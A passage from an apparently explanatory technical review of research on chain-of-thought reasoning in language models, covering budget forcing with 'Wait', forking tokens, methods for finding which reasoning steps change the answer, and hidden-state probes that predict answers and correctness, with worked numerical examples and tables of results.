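Later studies found that the gains are unreliable. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the s1 model improved after the fourth "Wait" and got worse after the fifth. The paper also argues that most of the apparent relation between reasoning length and accuracy comes from cutting chains short. A model forced to stop early does badly, so accuracy rises as the limit is relaxed, but this doesn't mean that reasoning past the point where the model would normally stop will help.

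*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) also reports that accuracy first rises and then falls as "Wait" is repeated. It attributes the early gains to more varied responses, which can reach the correct answer more often even if the reasoning is no better. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), the researchers alternated "Wait" with phrases such as "Alternatively" and "But hold on" to prevent endless repetition, but one 7-billion-parameter model's performance still dipped after eight rounds.

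A second forced round can lower accuracy even if the first raised it using the same word and procedure. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and the first round corrects 10% of its wrong answers but spoils 3% of its right ones. Accuracy rises to 62.2%. If the remaining errors are harder to find, and the next round corrects only 2% of them while again spoiling 3% of the right answers, accuracy falls to 61.1%.

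The benefit also depends on whether reasoning can supply the information the model lacks. Rechecking can expose a mistake in a division, but it may not help a model that never learned the relevant date. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) applied budget forcing to questions that depend on knowing facts, and the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-14B fluctuated as their reasoning chains grew.

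Adding "wait" can also make the model repeat the word. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* describes an experiment on 100 responses that contained no "wait". Inserting one made the model about 100 times as likely to write another over the next 20 positions. The word affects what the model writes next, but repeating it doesn't necessarily produce a useful check.

### Forking tokens

A different line of research asks which tokens matter during training. At some points in a chain, the model is nearly certain what to write next, while at others several continuations are plausible. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

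H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. After "48 − 30 =", a model might give "18" a probability of 99% and one other token 1%, for an entropy of 0.08 bits. After "18 rolls are left.", it might give "Therefore" 40%, "Wait" 30% and "The" 30%, for an entropy of 1.57 bits. Researchers call tokens at such uncertain points forking tokens, because the choice can send the chain in different directions.

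*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) compared two ways of training Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. One updated the model using every token in its responses, and the other used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Across six benchmarks, ignoring the other 80% did not reduce the benefit of training and sometimes increased it.

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of choices that led to correct answers. If the model already writes "18" with 99% probability, training can raise that probability only slightly. When the probability is split between continuing, checking and trying another method, changing it can alter the rest of the solution.

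"Wait" may appear at a fork, where several continuations are plausible, or at a point where it is almost inevitable. In the responses with the most "waits" in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, the model had given the word an average probability of 88% where it appeared, so many of those "waits" were closer to habits than to open choices. A fork can also occur at an ordinary word, such as the first word of a new equation, and this may be how models improve through reinforcement learning without ever writing "wait".

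The choice at a fork can therefore matter even if the particular word does not. If "Wait, the question asks for bags" and "The question asks for bags" lead to the same division, the useful choice was to return to the question. The 20% result also does not mean that a chain could leave out the other 80% of its tokens. The model may need no further training to write "18", but it still needs that number when it divides by 6.

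## At which step does a chain improve the answer?

Which steps help most depends on whether the model is allowed to keep reasoning after them. If it is, they are often ideas and changes of plan, but if it must answer immediately, they tend to be calculations. In both cases, a few steps produce most of the improvement, though a step that seems to change nothing may still be necessary.

### Letting the model continue

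*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* measures a partial chain by its potential, the probability that the model ends with the correct answer if it continues freely:

potential(c) = P(final answer is correct | question, partial chain c)

The researchers estimate each potential from 128 continuations, so the estimate is 75% if 96 of them end correctly. When the true value is near 50%, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

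A late partial chain might do better just because the model has less left to write before it runs out of tokens. To prevent this, the researchers limit the combined length of the partial chain and its continuation to 32,000 tokens.

### Making the model answer at once

In the forced answering of Scalena and colleagues, the model's confidence pᵢ is the probability of the first token of its immediate answer after i sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

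i* = the value of i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is largest

This measurement tracks the model's final answer, correct or not, while the potential tracks the correct answer. The paper is also inconsistent about which token it measures. The main text uses the most probable token, which could begin any answer, while an appendix uses the first token of the final answer. The two tokens differ whenever the model is confident in an answer it later abandons.

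### One chain, two measurements

Suppose a model has to find the square root of 346 × 347 × 348 × 349 + 1. The hard part is noticing how the four numbers are related. The model then only has to do a long multiplication, which it always gets right when it writes out the steps. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two measurements might change. The last column shows the model's confidence in the correct answer, 120,755.

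| Last sentence written | Potential | Confidence if forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% |
| 1. We need the square root of 346 × 347 × 348 × 349 + 1. | 20% | 1% |
| 2. The product of the inner two numbers is exactly 2 more than the product of the outer two. | 90% | 1% |
| 3. If the outer product is a, we have a(a + 2) + 1 = (a + 1)², so the root is 346 × 349 + 1. | 100% | 5% |
| 4. 346 × 300 = 103,800 and 346 × 49 = 16,954. | 100% | 25% |
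| 5. These add up to 120,754. | 100% | 90% |
| 6. Adding 1 gives 120,755. | 100% | 100% |

The potential rises most at sentence 2, when the model still can't give the answer, but confidence rises most at sentence 5, which completes the multiplication. The potential stays flat during the multiplication because the model does it correctly in every continuation from sentence 3. A flat potential doesn't mean that the model could skip the multiplication. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* makes the same point about long multiplications, which a model may do reliably but still need to do.

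The potential at the start of a chain therefore already includes the benefit of the reasoning the model is about to write. If a model always solves a problem with a chain and never without one, its potential is 100% from the first token, so no step appears to help.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning mode on, the share of chains whose potential stayed above 50% throughout rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that reasoning mode helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it begins to respond. But a high initial potential may just mean that the model reliably solves the problem while reasoning. Forcing the model to answer at the start of the chain would distinguish the two cases.

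### Insights, tangents and lucky guesses

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* measured the potential of chains for AIME 2024 problems. It kept only chains that ended correctly, on problems that the model did not always solve. The researchers divided each chain into 20 pieces and looked for four patterns:

- **Steady:** the potential never falls by more than 10 points from one piece to the next.
- **Insight:** one piece raises the potential by at least 40 points, before the last two pieces.
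- **Tangent:** the potential falls by at least 30 points, either at once or gradually.
- **Late guess:** the potential is still below 5% at the second-to-last point.

| Model | Steady | Insight | Tangent | Late guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 46% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
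| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Insights were less common on MATH-500, where they appeared in 19% to 30% of correct chains. In one AIME problem about a box, the potential fell when Qwen2.5-7B applied a standard inequality, which was valid but gave too loose a bound to solve the problem. The potential later rose when the model stated that two sides had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation.

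A step that a person would find easy can help a model more than a harder one. In a problem about a walk with a coffee break, a small Qwen2.5 model set up two equations and solved them for the walking speed, which raised its potential only slightly. Substituting the speed into an equation to find the length of the break raised its potential much more.

Late guesses are correct answers that the chain did little to produce. In one example, Qwen3-0.6B answered 80 after long, unhelpful reasoning and wrote that the reasoning did not support this number. Measured by accuracy alone, the chain succeeded, but the potential stayed low until the answer appeared.

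#### Noise and selection

The table probably makes chains look more erratic than they are. If the true potential stayed at 50%, about one comparison in 18 would show a drop of more than 10 points by chance, and each curve contains 19 comparisons. Many flat curves would therefore fail the test for steadiness. This kind of noise is much too small to produce the 40-point rises that define insights.

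Keeping only correct chains also makes the average potential rise. Suppose that the potential is 50% and that the next sentence is equally likely to move it to 70% or 30%. The average over all chains stays at 50%. Of the chains that end correctly, however, 70% will have passed through the higher value, so their average is

0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) proves in general that the expected change in the potential, over all the ways a model might continue, is always zero. An upward trend among correct chains is therefore no evidence that a typical sentence helps. A large jump at a particular sentence is better evidence that the sentence helped, because it shows that it was better than what the model would usually have written there.

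#### Giving a weak model part of a stronger model's chain

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* also tested whether an insight from one model helps another. Qwen3-0.6B received the beginning of a chain written by Qwen3-32B or GPT-OSS-20B and continued it. As little as 20% of the chain raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on AIME 2025, including on problems it had not solved before. Chains from its own model family helped more, but those from GPT-OSS-20B also helped.

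This suggests that a chain carries useful content in a form that more than one model can read. That content may not always be an insight. Some models reach their final answer early, so the first fifth of a chain may already contain it, and the weaker model could simply copy it.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues measured forced answers in three models on mathematics, logic and science questions. To select chains that helped, they kept only those where the direct answer was wrong and the full chain raised confidence by at least 50 percentage points. They also dropped the roughly 9% of chains in which a different answer shared its first token with the final answer.

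In 3,119 chains from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest. Every chain has a largest rise, even if confidence increases steadily, but a steady increase would give a ratio close to 1. These chains usually had one step at which the model became able to answer.

The cause of the jump is less clear. The jump may come at the sentence that works out the answer, or at one that states it in a form the model can copy. In the square-root example, the model could calculate the answer from sentence 4 with some difficulty, but after sentence 5 it only has to add 1.

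The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma-4-26B reached it after 13% to 23% of the chain's tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. These figures cover only chains that passed the filters, which excluded questions the model could answer directly and chains that left it unsure.

#### Corrupting numbers on either side

To test whether the text before the boundary matters more, Scalena and colleagues changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains for AIME 2025 by 1 to 5. They then forced the model to answer and checked whether its answer matched the original.

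| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The model clearly uses numbers that come before the boundary, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two parts. When the researchers changed the earlier numbers, they also deleted everything after the boundary, so the model had no correct copy of the calculation to use. When they changed the later numbers, they kept the earlier part intact, which gave the model everything it needed. A fairer test would corrupt the earlier numbers and leave the rest of the chain in place.

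Scalena and colleagues conclude that the steps after the boundary have little or no influence on the answer. Their truncation results support this for unaltered chains, since the model gives the same answer without those steps. However, the later steps can still influence the model, since changing half of their numbers in the corruption test changed 28% of the answers.

Later steps may also protect the answer in ways this test can't detect. Scalena and colleagues caution that these steps might help with follow-up questions or calibrate the model's confidence.

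### When a forced answer is misleading

A model forced to answer partway through a chain has to give an answer even if it has not reached a conclusion. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) used two wordings to request an answer at the same point of the same chain. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. Many early answers therefore depend on how the request is worded.

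An answer can be wrong even when the model repeats it. In one chain, a model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. When Mo and colleagues stopped 684 chains as soon as three consecutive forced answers agreed, 27.5% of the answers were correct, compared with 85.2% at the end of the chains.

Confidence seems to be a better guide than agreement for deciding when to stop a chain. A stopping method based on the model's confidence saved 28% of the tokens and lost 0.5 points of accuracy, while the best rule based on agreement lost 6 points for the same saving. This gives some support to measuring confidence, as Scalena and colleagues do, though their boundary differs from this stopping rule.

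#### Partial results that look like answers

Scalena and colleagues use the term "mid-guess" for an answer that the model gives confidently when forced to answer but later abandons. They interpret mid-guesses as hypotheses that the model considers and then revises. Different chains for the same question often had the same mid-guesses, with a median overlap of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some mid-guesses may instead be intermediate values. For example, a model forced to answer partway through the baker's chain might give 18. Nearly every correct solution calculates 18, so different chains could also produce the same mid-guess this way.

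Dalton found a pattern that fits this explanation by forcing Olmo-3 models to answer at different points during multi-digit additions. Many could give the correct sum before any reasoning, but accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered near the end of the chain. Dalton suggests that a half-finished calculation may shift the model towards partial results, even if the model still has the information it needs for the final answer.

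The models also settled on the correct answer much later than those in the study by Scalena and colleagues. Halfway through the chain, at most 18.8% of runs in any group gave the correct answer at that point and at every later point. At 80% of the chain, the figure was at most 44.4%. Column-by-column addition completes the answer only at the end, which may explain part of the difference. Dalton's definition of commitment is also stricter, because one later mistake postpones it. The analysis also includes problems that the models could solve directly.

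#### A false correction

Zhou and colleagues measured forced answers and free continuations at the same points. They chose 90 points where R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B would answer correctly if forced, then inserted a sentence saying there had been an error and suggesting a wrong answer.

| After the inserted sentence | Correct |
|---|---|
| Forced answer | 32.2% |
| Free continuation | 93.6% |

Without the inserted sentence, 94.4% of continuations were correct. The false correction therefore greatly changed the immediate answer but barely affected the potential. The model usually recovered if it could keep reasoning.

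Continuing the chain also rarely did harm when there was no misleading sentence. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points in chains where the forced answer was correct and sampled four continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points. Most of the losses came from a few problems. This agrees with the finding that later steps seldom change the answer, although the forced answer can be correct at a point that is not the commitment boundary.

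### Replacing one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually large effect on the rest of the chain. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write a different one. They then counted only the replacements that differed enough in meaning from the original.

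The importance of a sentence is the difference between the two sets of final answers:

importance = D(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with the original sentence)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that with the original sentence a model answers "19" 90% of the time and "20" 10% of the time, while with a different sentence it gives each answer half the time. The importance is

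0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.74 bits

The score would also be 0.74 if the original sentence gave "20" a 90% probability. It therefore shows that a sentence affects the answer, but not whether the sentence improves it. Du and colleagues criticize the score for this reason and prefer to measure the change in the probability of a particular answer.

#### Plans and changes of direction

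Bogdan and colleagues applied both this method and forced answering to the same chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Under forced answering, calculations had the largest effect. When the model could continue, sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those that returned to an earlier step, had a larger effect than calculations or recalled facts.

One problem asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is written as 110, without a leading zero. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and its chance of eventually answering correctly rose sharply. Forced answering did not detect this increase, because the model could not yet produce the correct answer.

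These results come from 20 chains on 10 problems, all of which the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Du and colleagues used the same sentence types in a larger study and found a partly different pattern. They counted a step as important if it probably changed the chance of reaching the model's own final answer by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of steps qualified with Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning mode off, and a smaller share did with it on.

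In correct chains with reasoning mode off, steps that expressed doubt or checked earlier work were the most likely to be important. With reasoning mode on, the most likely were calculations and expressions of doubt. The two studies therefore agree that reconsidering earlier work can matter, but they don't agree that planning always matters more than calculation.

#### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea. If we delete "18 rolls are left" from the baker's chain, the model may calculate the 18 again two sentences later and reach the same answer, even though it needed the number. *Thought Branches* (2025) therefore measures how often an experimenter has to intervene to keep an idea out, and compares the original chain with chains in which the idea never returns. For a similar reason, Nikankin and colleagues altered groups of steps rather than single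 steps.

Du and colleagues also point out that the estimate becomes unreliable for steps that the model nearly always takes, because few of the sampled replacements will have a different meaning. The long multiplication in the square-root example would be hard to study this way, since almost every continuation would contain it.

### Token count

Confidence and potential often rise in jumps along the chain. This is evidence against the simplest token-count explanation, in which every token helps equally and both should rise gradually. But tokens in a flat stretch may still have helped, as the long multiplication shows.

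A more direct test compares continuing a partial chain with starting again, using the same total number of tokens. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, ran this test with two small models on 89 mathematics problems. In all nine cases where the token counts could be matched exactly, continuing the chain worked better, with a median advantage of 31 points. The content of the existing tokens therefore mattered, not just their number. The advantage is probably larger than for a typical chain, because Bulut selected these cases partly for the success of their continuations.

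The same study shows how a token limit can create a false breakthrough. Bulut allowed each continuation 1,024 tokens of reasoning. If a solution takes 3,000 tokens, success will rise suddenly once about 2,000 of them are in place, even if no single step was especially difficult. Of 178 combinations of model and problem, only one showed a breakthrough that remained unexplained after the restart tests. In 127 of the others, the model either succeeded almost at once or did not solve the problem, so there was little to explain. In 37 more, a fresh attempt with 4,096 tokens succeeded.

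Averages over many chains can also hide improvement. Zhou and colleagues followed chains from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens and forced an answer every 512 tokens. Accuracy among the chains still running fell by 8.3 points. The chains that continued through each interval tended to improve, and these gains added 8.5 points in total, but chains on easier problems finished earlier, and their exit lowered the average by 16.8 points.

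### Intermediate values

Forced answering gives the clearest support for the intermediate-value explanation. Calculation steps change the immediate answer most, and changing the numbers before the commitment boundary often changes that answer too. However, the method favours this explanation because it measures what the model can do with the results written so far, so a plan whose results come later scores low.

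The potential suggests that intermediate values in the narrow sense are not enough. In the square-root example, sentence 2 states a relation that shows which calculation to do, but it contains no result to use in the next calculation. The gains from insights and plans therefore fit the broader version of the explanation that Wang and Reid discuss.

### Keywords

Scalena and colleagues found that the sentence openers "wait" and "but" were each about as common before the commitment boundary as after it. These words are therefore a poor sign of whether the model is still changing its answer.

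Similar sentences can also have very different effects. Du and colleagues describe a chain in which the model wrote "Alternatively" and suggested checking the problem setup, which did not change its chance of reaching the correct answer. Later it wrote "Alternatively" again and suggested that the coordinates of one point might be wrong. It found a sign error, and its chance of reaching the correct answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

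Sentences that express doubt are important, but this doesn't show that their keywords matter, because resampling replaces the whole sentence. As in the experiments that ban keywords, the useful part may be the check that follows. A single word can still make a difference, as in one chain from *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* where the potential jumped at the word "corresponding". The researchers suggest that this word led the model to write down the values it needed, since without it the model tended to continue with unnecessary calculations.

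Du and colleagues trained language models to find the important steps from the text alone, but even these did poorly. In correct chains, the models' average precision was at most 0.10, while estimates from a separate half of the sampled continuations scored above 0.5.

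## Can a probe find that step in the hidden states?

A probe can usually detect that a model's answer has become fixed, but it rarely identifies the exact sentence where this happened. Its main advantage is that it needs little extra compute, because it reads hidden states that the model computes anyway, while forced answering and resampling need many extra runs of the model. A probe's findings depend on its training labels, and most probes learn to predict the answer or its correctness rather than the step where the answer became fixed.

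### Building a probe

A linear probe turns a hidden state into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose a hidden state has only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.5, −2) and b is 0. The score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the probability is 62%.

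An experimenter builds such a probe in four steps:

1. Run the model on many questions and save the hidden states at a chosen layer and position.
2. Label each state, for example "yes" if the model's answer was correct and "no" if it was wrong.
3. Adjust w and b until "yes" states get high probabilities and "no" states get low ones. The language model itself does not change.
4. Test the probe on questions that played no part in its training.

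The last step matters because hidden states from the same chain resemble each other, so a probe trained on some of them and tested on others can score well just by recognising the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four. Its probe predicts whether a hidden state from a chain, copied into a run without a chain, makes the model answer correctly. On average, 17% of the copied states led to a correct answer for Llama 3.1 8B and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

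With labels this uneven, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 83% of the time for Llama. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that the probe scores a random "yes" state higher than a random "no" state. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

A simpler way to choose the weights is to average the hidden states in each class and subtract one average from the other. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) does this for yes-or-no questions, using the hidden state at the last token before the chain begins. A probe at that token can show what the model has computed from the question, but not what any step of the chain adds.

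### Pooling over positions

A probe that reads one hidden state fails if the information is somewhere else. In the baker's chain, the state at "18" may carry the number of rolls left, while the state at the next comma may not. An attention probe deals with this by learning where to look. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give the formula that later studies of reasoning chains adopted:

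score = Σₜ aₜ × (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) ÷ Σₛ exp(q · hₛ)

The sums run over all token positions. The probe learns two lists of weights: q determines how much each position counts, and v determines what the probe looks for there. The shares aₜ add up to 1.

Suppose a chain has three positions, with q · h equal to 0, 2 and 0, and v · h equal to 0, 3 and −1. The middle position gets 79% of the weight and the others about 11% each, so the score is about 2.3. A plain average would give 0.67. A probe that read only the last position would give −1 and predict the wrong label.

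Kantamneni and colleagues introduced this probe to make a comparison fairer. They were testing probes built on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into simpler features. These probes outperformed ordinary ones on 19.6% of datasets when they pooled information from every token and the ordinary probes used only the last one. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could pool too, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more tokens.

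### Four things a probe can predict

Suppose two chains for the baker's problem both reach the sentence "So the answer is 18", which confuses rolls with bags. One chain later corrects this to 3, and the other keeps 18. At that sentence, four common targets give these labels:

| Target | Chain that later changes to 3 | Chain that keeps 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer the model will give | 3 | 18 |
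| Whether its current answer is correct | No | No |
| Whether the chain will succeed | Yes | No |
| Stage of answer formation | Mid-guess | Final guess |

Only the stage labels directly mark where a model settles on an answer. A probe trained to predict something else can still locate a step if it is applied at every position and its output jumps at one of them. But a probe that predicts success can miss necessary calculations, because it estimates the chain's potential (its chance of reaching a correct answer), which can stay flat while the model does them.

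*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) looks for a different step, the one after which a failing chain can no longer recover. Labeling a chain by its final answer doesn't show where the chain went wrong, so the paper also trains probes on the success rates of continuations from each point and on the position of the fatal step.

### Predicting success before the chain begins

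In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from hidden states whether a chain will succeed. They collected chains from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect chains, so guessing would score 50%. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers rather than a linear probe. For comparison, they trained BERT, an older text classifier, on the words alone.

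| Model and problems | BERT, before the chain | Probe, before the chain | Probe, after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA | 53.5% | 60.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama, olympiad problems | 69.1% | 76.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama, Chinese school exercises | 66.2% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Mistral, AQuA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral, olympiad problems | 68.8% | 71.8% | 75.9% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exercises | 65.5% | 67.1% | 71.4% |

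Using hidden states from before the chain began, the probe beat BERT by 1.6 to 7.3 points. Each test set had 1,000 chains, so the smallest differences could be chance. The model had processed only the question before starting the chain, so the probe may mostly detect how hard the question is for the model.

The finished chain helped the probe a great deal on AQuA, but little or not at all on the other two datasets for Llama. Some of the rise for Mistral comes from the wording. Its wrong chains often included the claim that the answer options contained a mistake, and BERT, which was also given this text, rose to 71.8%.

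A chain can keep helping the model even when the probe's predictions barely improve. On the Chinese exercises, the probe for Llama scored 67.2% at predicting which chains would succeed halfway through the chain and 70.9% at the end. Afzal and colleagues also interrupted 100 of these chains and requested an answer. The model was right 33 times when they stopped it halfway and 47 times when they stopped it after 99% of the chain, compared with 24 times without a chain.

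*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made a similar comparison 48 tokens into the chain, using only chains that had not yet stated an answer. The model it studied runs its layers repeatedly for each token. Hidden states predicted success with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words in the prompt and the 48 tokens. Only 45 of the 412 chains were wrong, so the estimated difference is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.206). The paper also says that hidden states do not outperform every method based on the visible text.

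### Checking the current answer

A reasoning model often proposes several answers before it stops. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each one was correct. They divided chains from six models into attempts, starting a new attempt at phrases such as "wait", "alternatively" and "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash then found the answer in each attempt and graded it. The probe's input was the last layer's hidden state at the end of the attempt. The probe could include a small hidden layer, but a linear probe often worked equally well.

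The AUC was above 0.7 in nearly every case and above 0.9 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, although that test contained only 104 answers to 25 problems. The probabilities were also well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers rated 80% likely to be correct were correct. The average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy was usually 10 percentage points or less.

Performance on new kinds of problem was less reliable. The table shows the AUC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

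| Training problems | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on mathematics did little better than guessing on the logic puzzles, though even a probe trained on those puzzles reached only 0.67. On AIME, the probabilities from the two mathematics probes were off by 25 to 28 points on average.

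The probe could partly predict whether an answer would be correct before the model wrote it. On MATH, its accuracy was 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt, 69% halfway, 74% near the end and 79% at its peak. These accuracies are weak evidence by themselves, because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" might score as well. But the AUC, which uneven labels distort less, also rose closer to the answer.

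Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the chain at the first answer that scored above a threshold. Without stopping, accuracy on MATH was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens at the same accuracy, and a threshold of 0.85 saved 24% at 88.2%. For a similar number of tokens, stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe. They conclude that the model encodes information about whether its answers are correct but fails to use it to determine when to stop.

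*ChainSearch* (2026) objects that this experiment probed only the last layer and set a limit of 10,000 tokens per problem. It also objects that MATH was public before the models were trained, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers instead of checking the reasoning.

### Reading the final answer throughout the chain

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict which answer a model would eventually give, right or wrong. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on questions with four options, so the probe only had to choose a letter. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which has exam questions that mostly require recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. They trained the probe on reasoning chains cut off at random points, so that it would work at any point in a chain.

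The table shows how often probes for R1 identified its final letter on MMLU-Redux, averaged over all positions.

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 88.0% |
| Linear probe on one token | 31.9% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.2% |

The linear probe did barely better than guessing, which would score about 28%. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model updates its answer at particular tokens rather than keeping it in the hidden state at every token. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with single hidden states because they read them where the model had just finished an attempt, not at arbitrary positions.

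The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers tuned the training settings for the attention probe and then reused them for the linear one. These settings matter a lot, since the attention probe scored only about 26% at the lowest learning rate they tried. A linear probe with settings tuned for it might do better.

#### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, both the attention probe and forced answering predicted R1's final answer well from the beginning of the chain. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and could decline to name an answer, matched them only later in the chain. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative,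 because the text does not show how confident the model already is.

On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy started much lower and rose gradually for all three methods. For R1, the probe's rate of improvement differed from the text reader's by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two datasets was weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

The GPQA probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux and averaged 68% accuracy for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. A weaker probe would detect the answer later even if the model settled on it just as early. But forced answering, which needs no training, also improved gradually, so the difference between easy and hard questions probably isn't an artefact of the probe.

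Answers were also easier to read early in larger models. On MMLU-Redux, average probe accuracy rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for R1. The larger models may be able to answer more of the questions without reasoning. Training problems may also have affected the results, because probes failed at most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model.

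*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) later looked for early answers in a smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on MMLU-Redux, but did not find them. Its probe read only the last 64 tokens, and one of the paper's control tests failed. The paper does not treat this result as contradicting Boppana and colleagues, because their model and probe were both stronger.

#### Stopping when the probe is confident

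Boppana and colleagues also used the probe to stop the chain early. Once its confidence in one option passed a threshold, they took that option as the answer without prompting the model for one. They report that this reduced token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

The paper's detailed results for R1 are different. At 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux, the method saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. At 80% confidence on GPQA-Diamond, it saved 50% and also kept 97%. The paper doesn't explain why the GPQA-Diamond saving exceeds the 30% maximum. Either way, the chains on recall questions contain far more text that the answer doesn't need.

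### Recognising the stage

A probe that chooses among four letters can't handle a question whose answer could be any number. Scalena and colleagues instead train a probe to predict the stage of answer formation, using labels from their forced-answering experiments. The labels depend on a confidence threshold halfway between the model's confidence without a chain and its confidence with the full chain. If those are 10% and 90%, the threshold is 50%. If confidence after a sentence is at or below the threshold, the label is "no guess". If confidence is higher, the label is "final guess" when the forced answer matches the model's eventual answer and "mid-guess" when it doesn't.

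The probe takes the hidden state at the end of each sentence as input. It pools these states over a window of recent sentences, as an attention probe does, and combines the result with the current sentence's state. It doesn't use later sentences, so it can run while the model generates text. The probe isn't strictly linear, because it sets negative values to zero before its last layer, although the paper calls the stages linearly decodable.

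The researchers trained a probe for each of three models on half of the MATH-500 questions and tested it on other questions from the same set. They then applied it without further training to AIME 2025, ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond. The table compares the probe's signal with the commitment boundary, which is the sentence where confidence rises most. Ranges cover the three new sets.

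| Model and test | Detected | Exact | Early | Missed | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 92% | 27% | 6% | 0% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b, new sets | 69–97% | 20–23% | 3–20% | 0% | 6–35% |
| Gemma-4-26B, MATH-500 | 62% | 15% | 16% | 25% | 55% |
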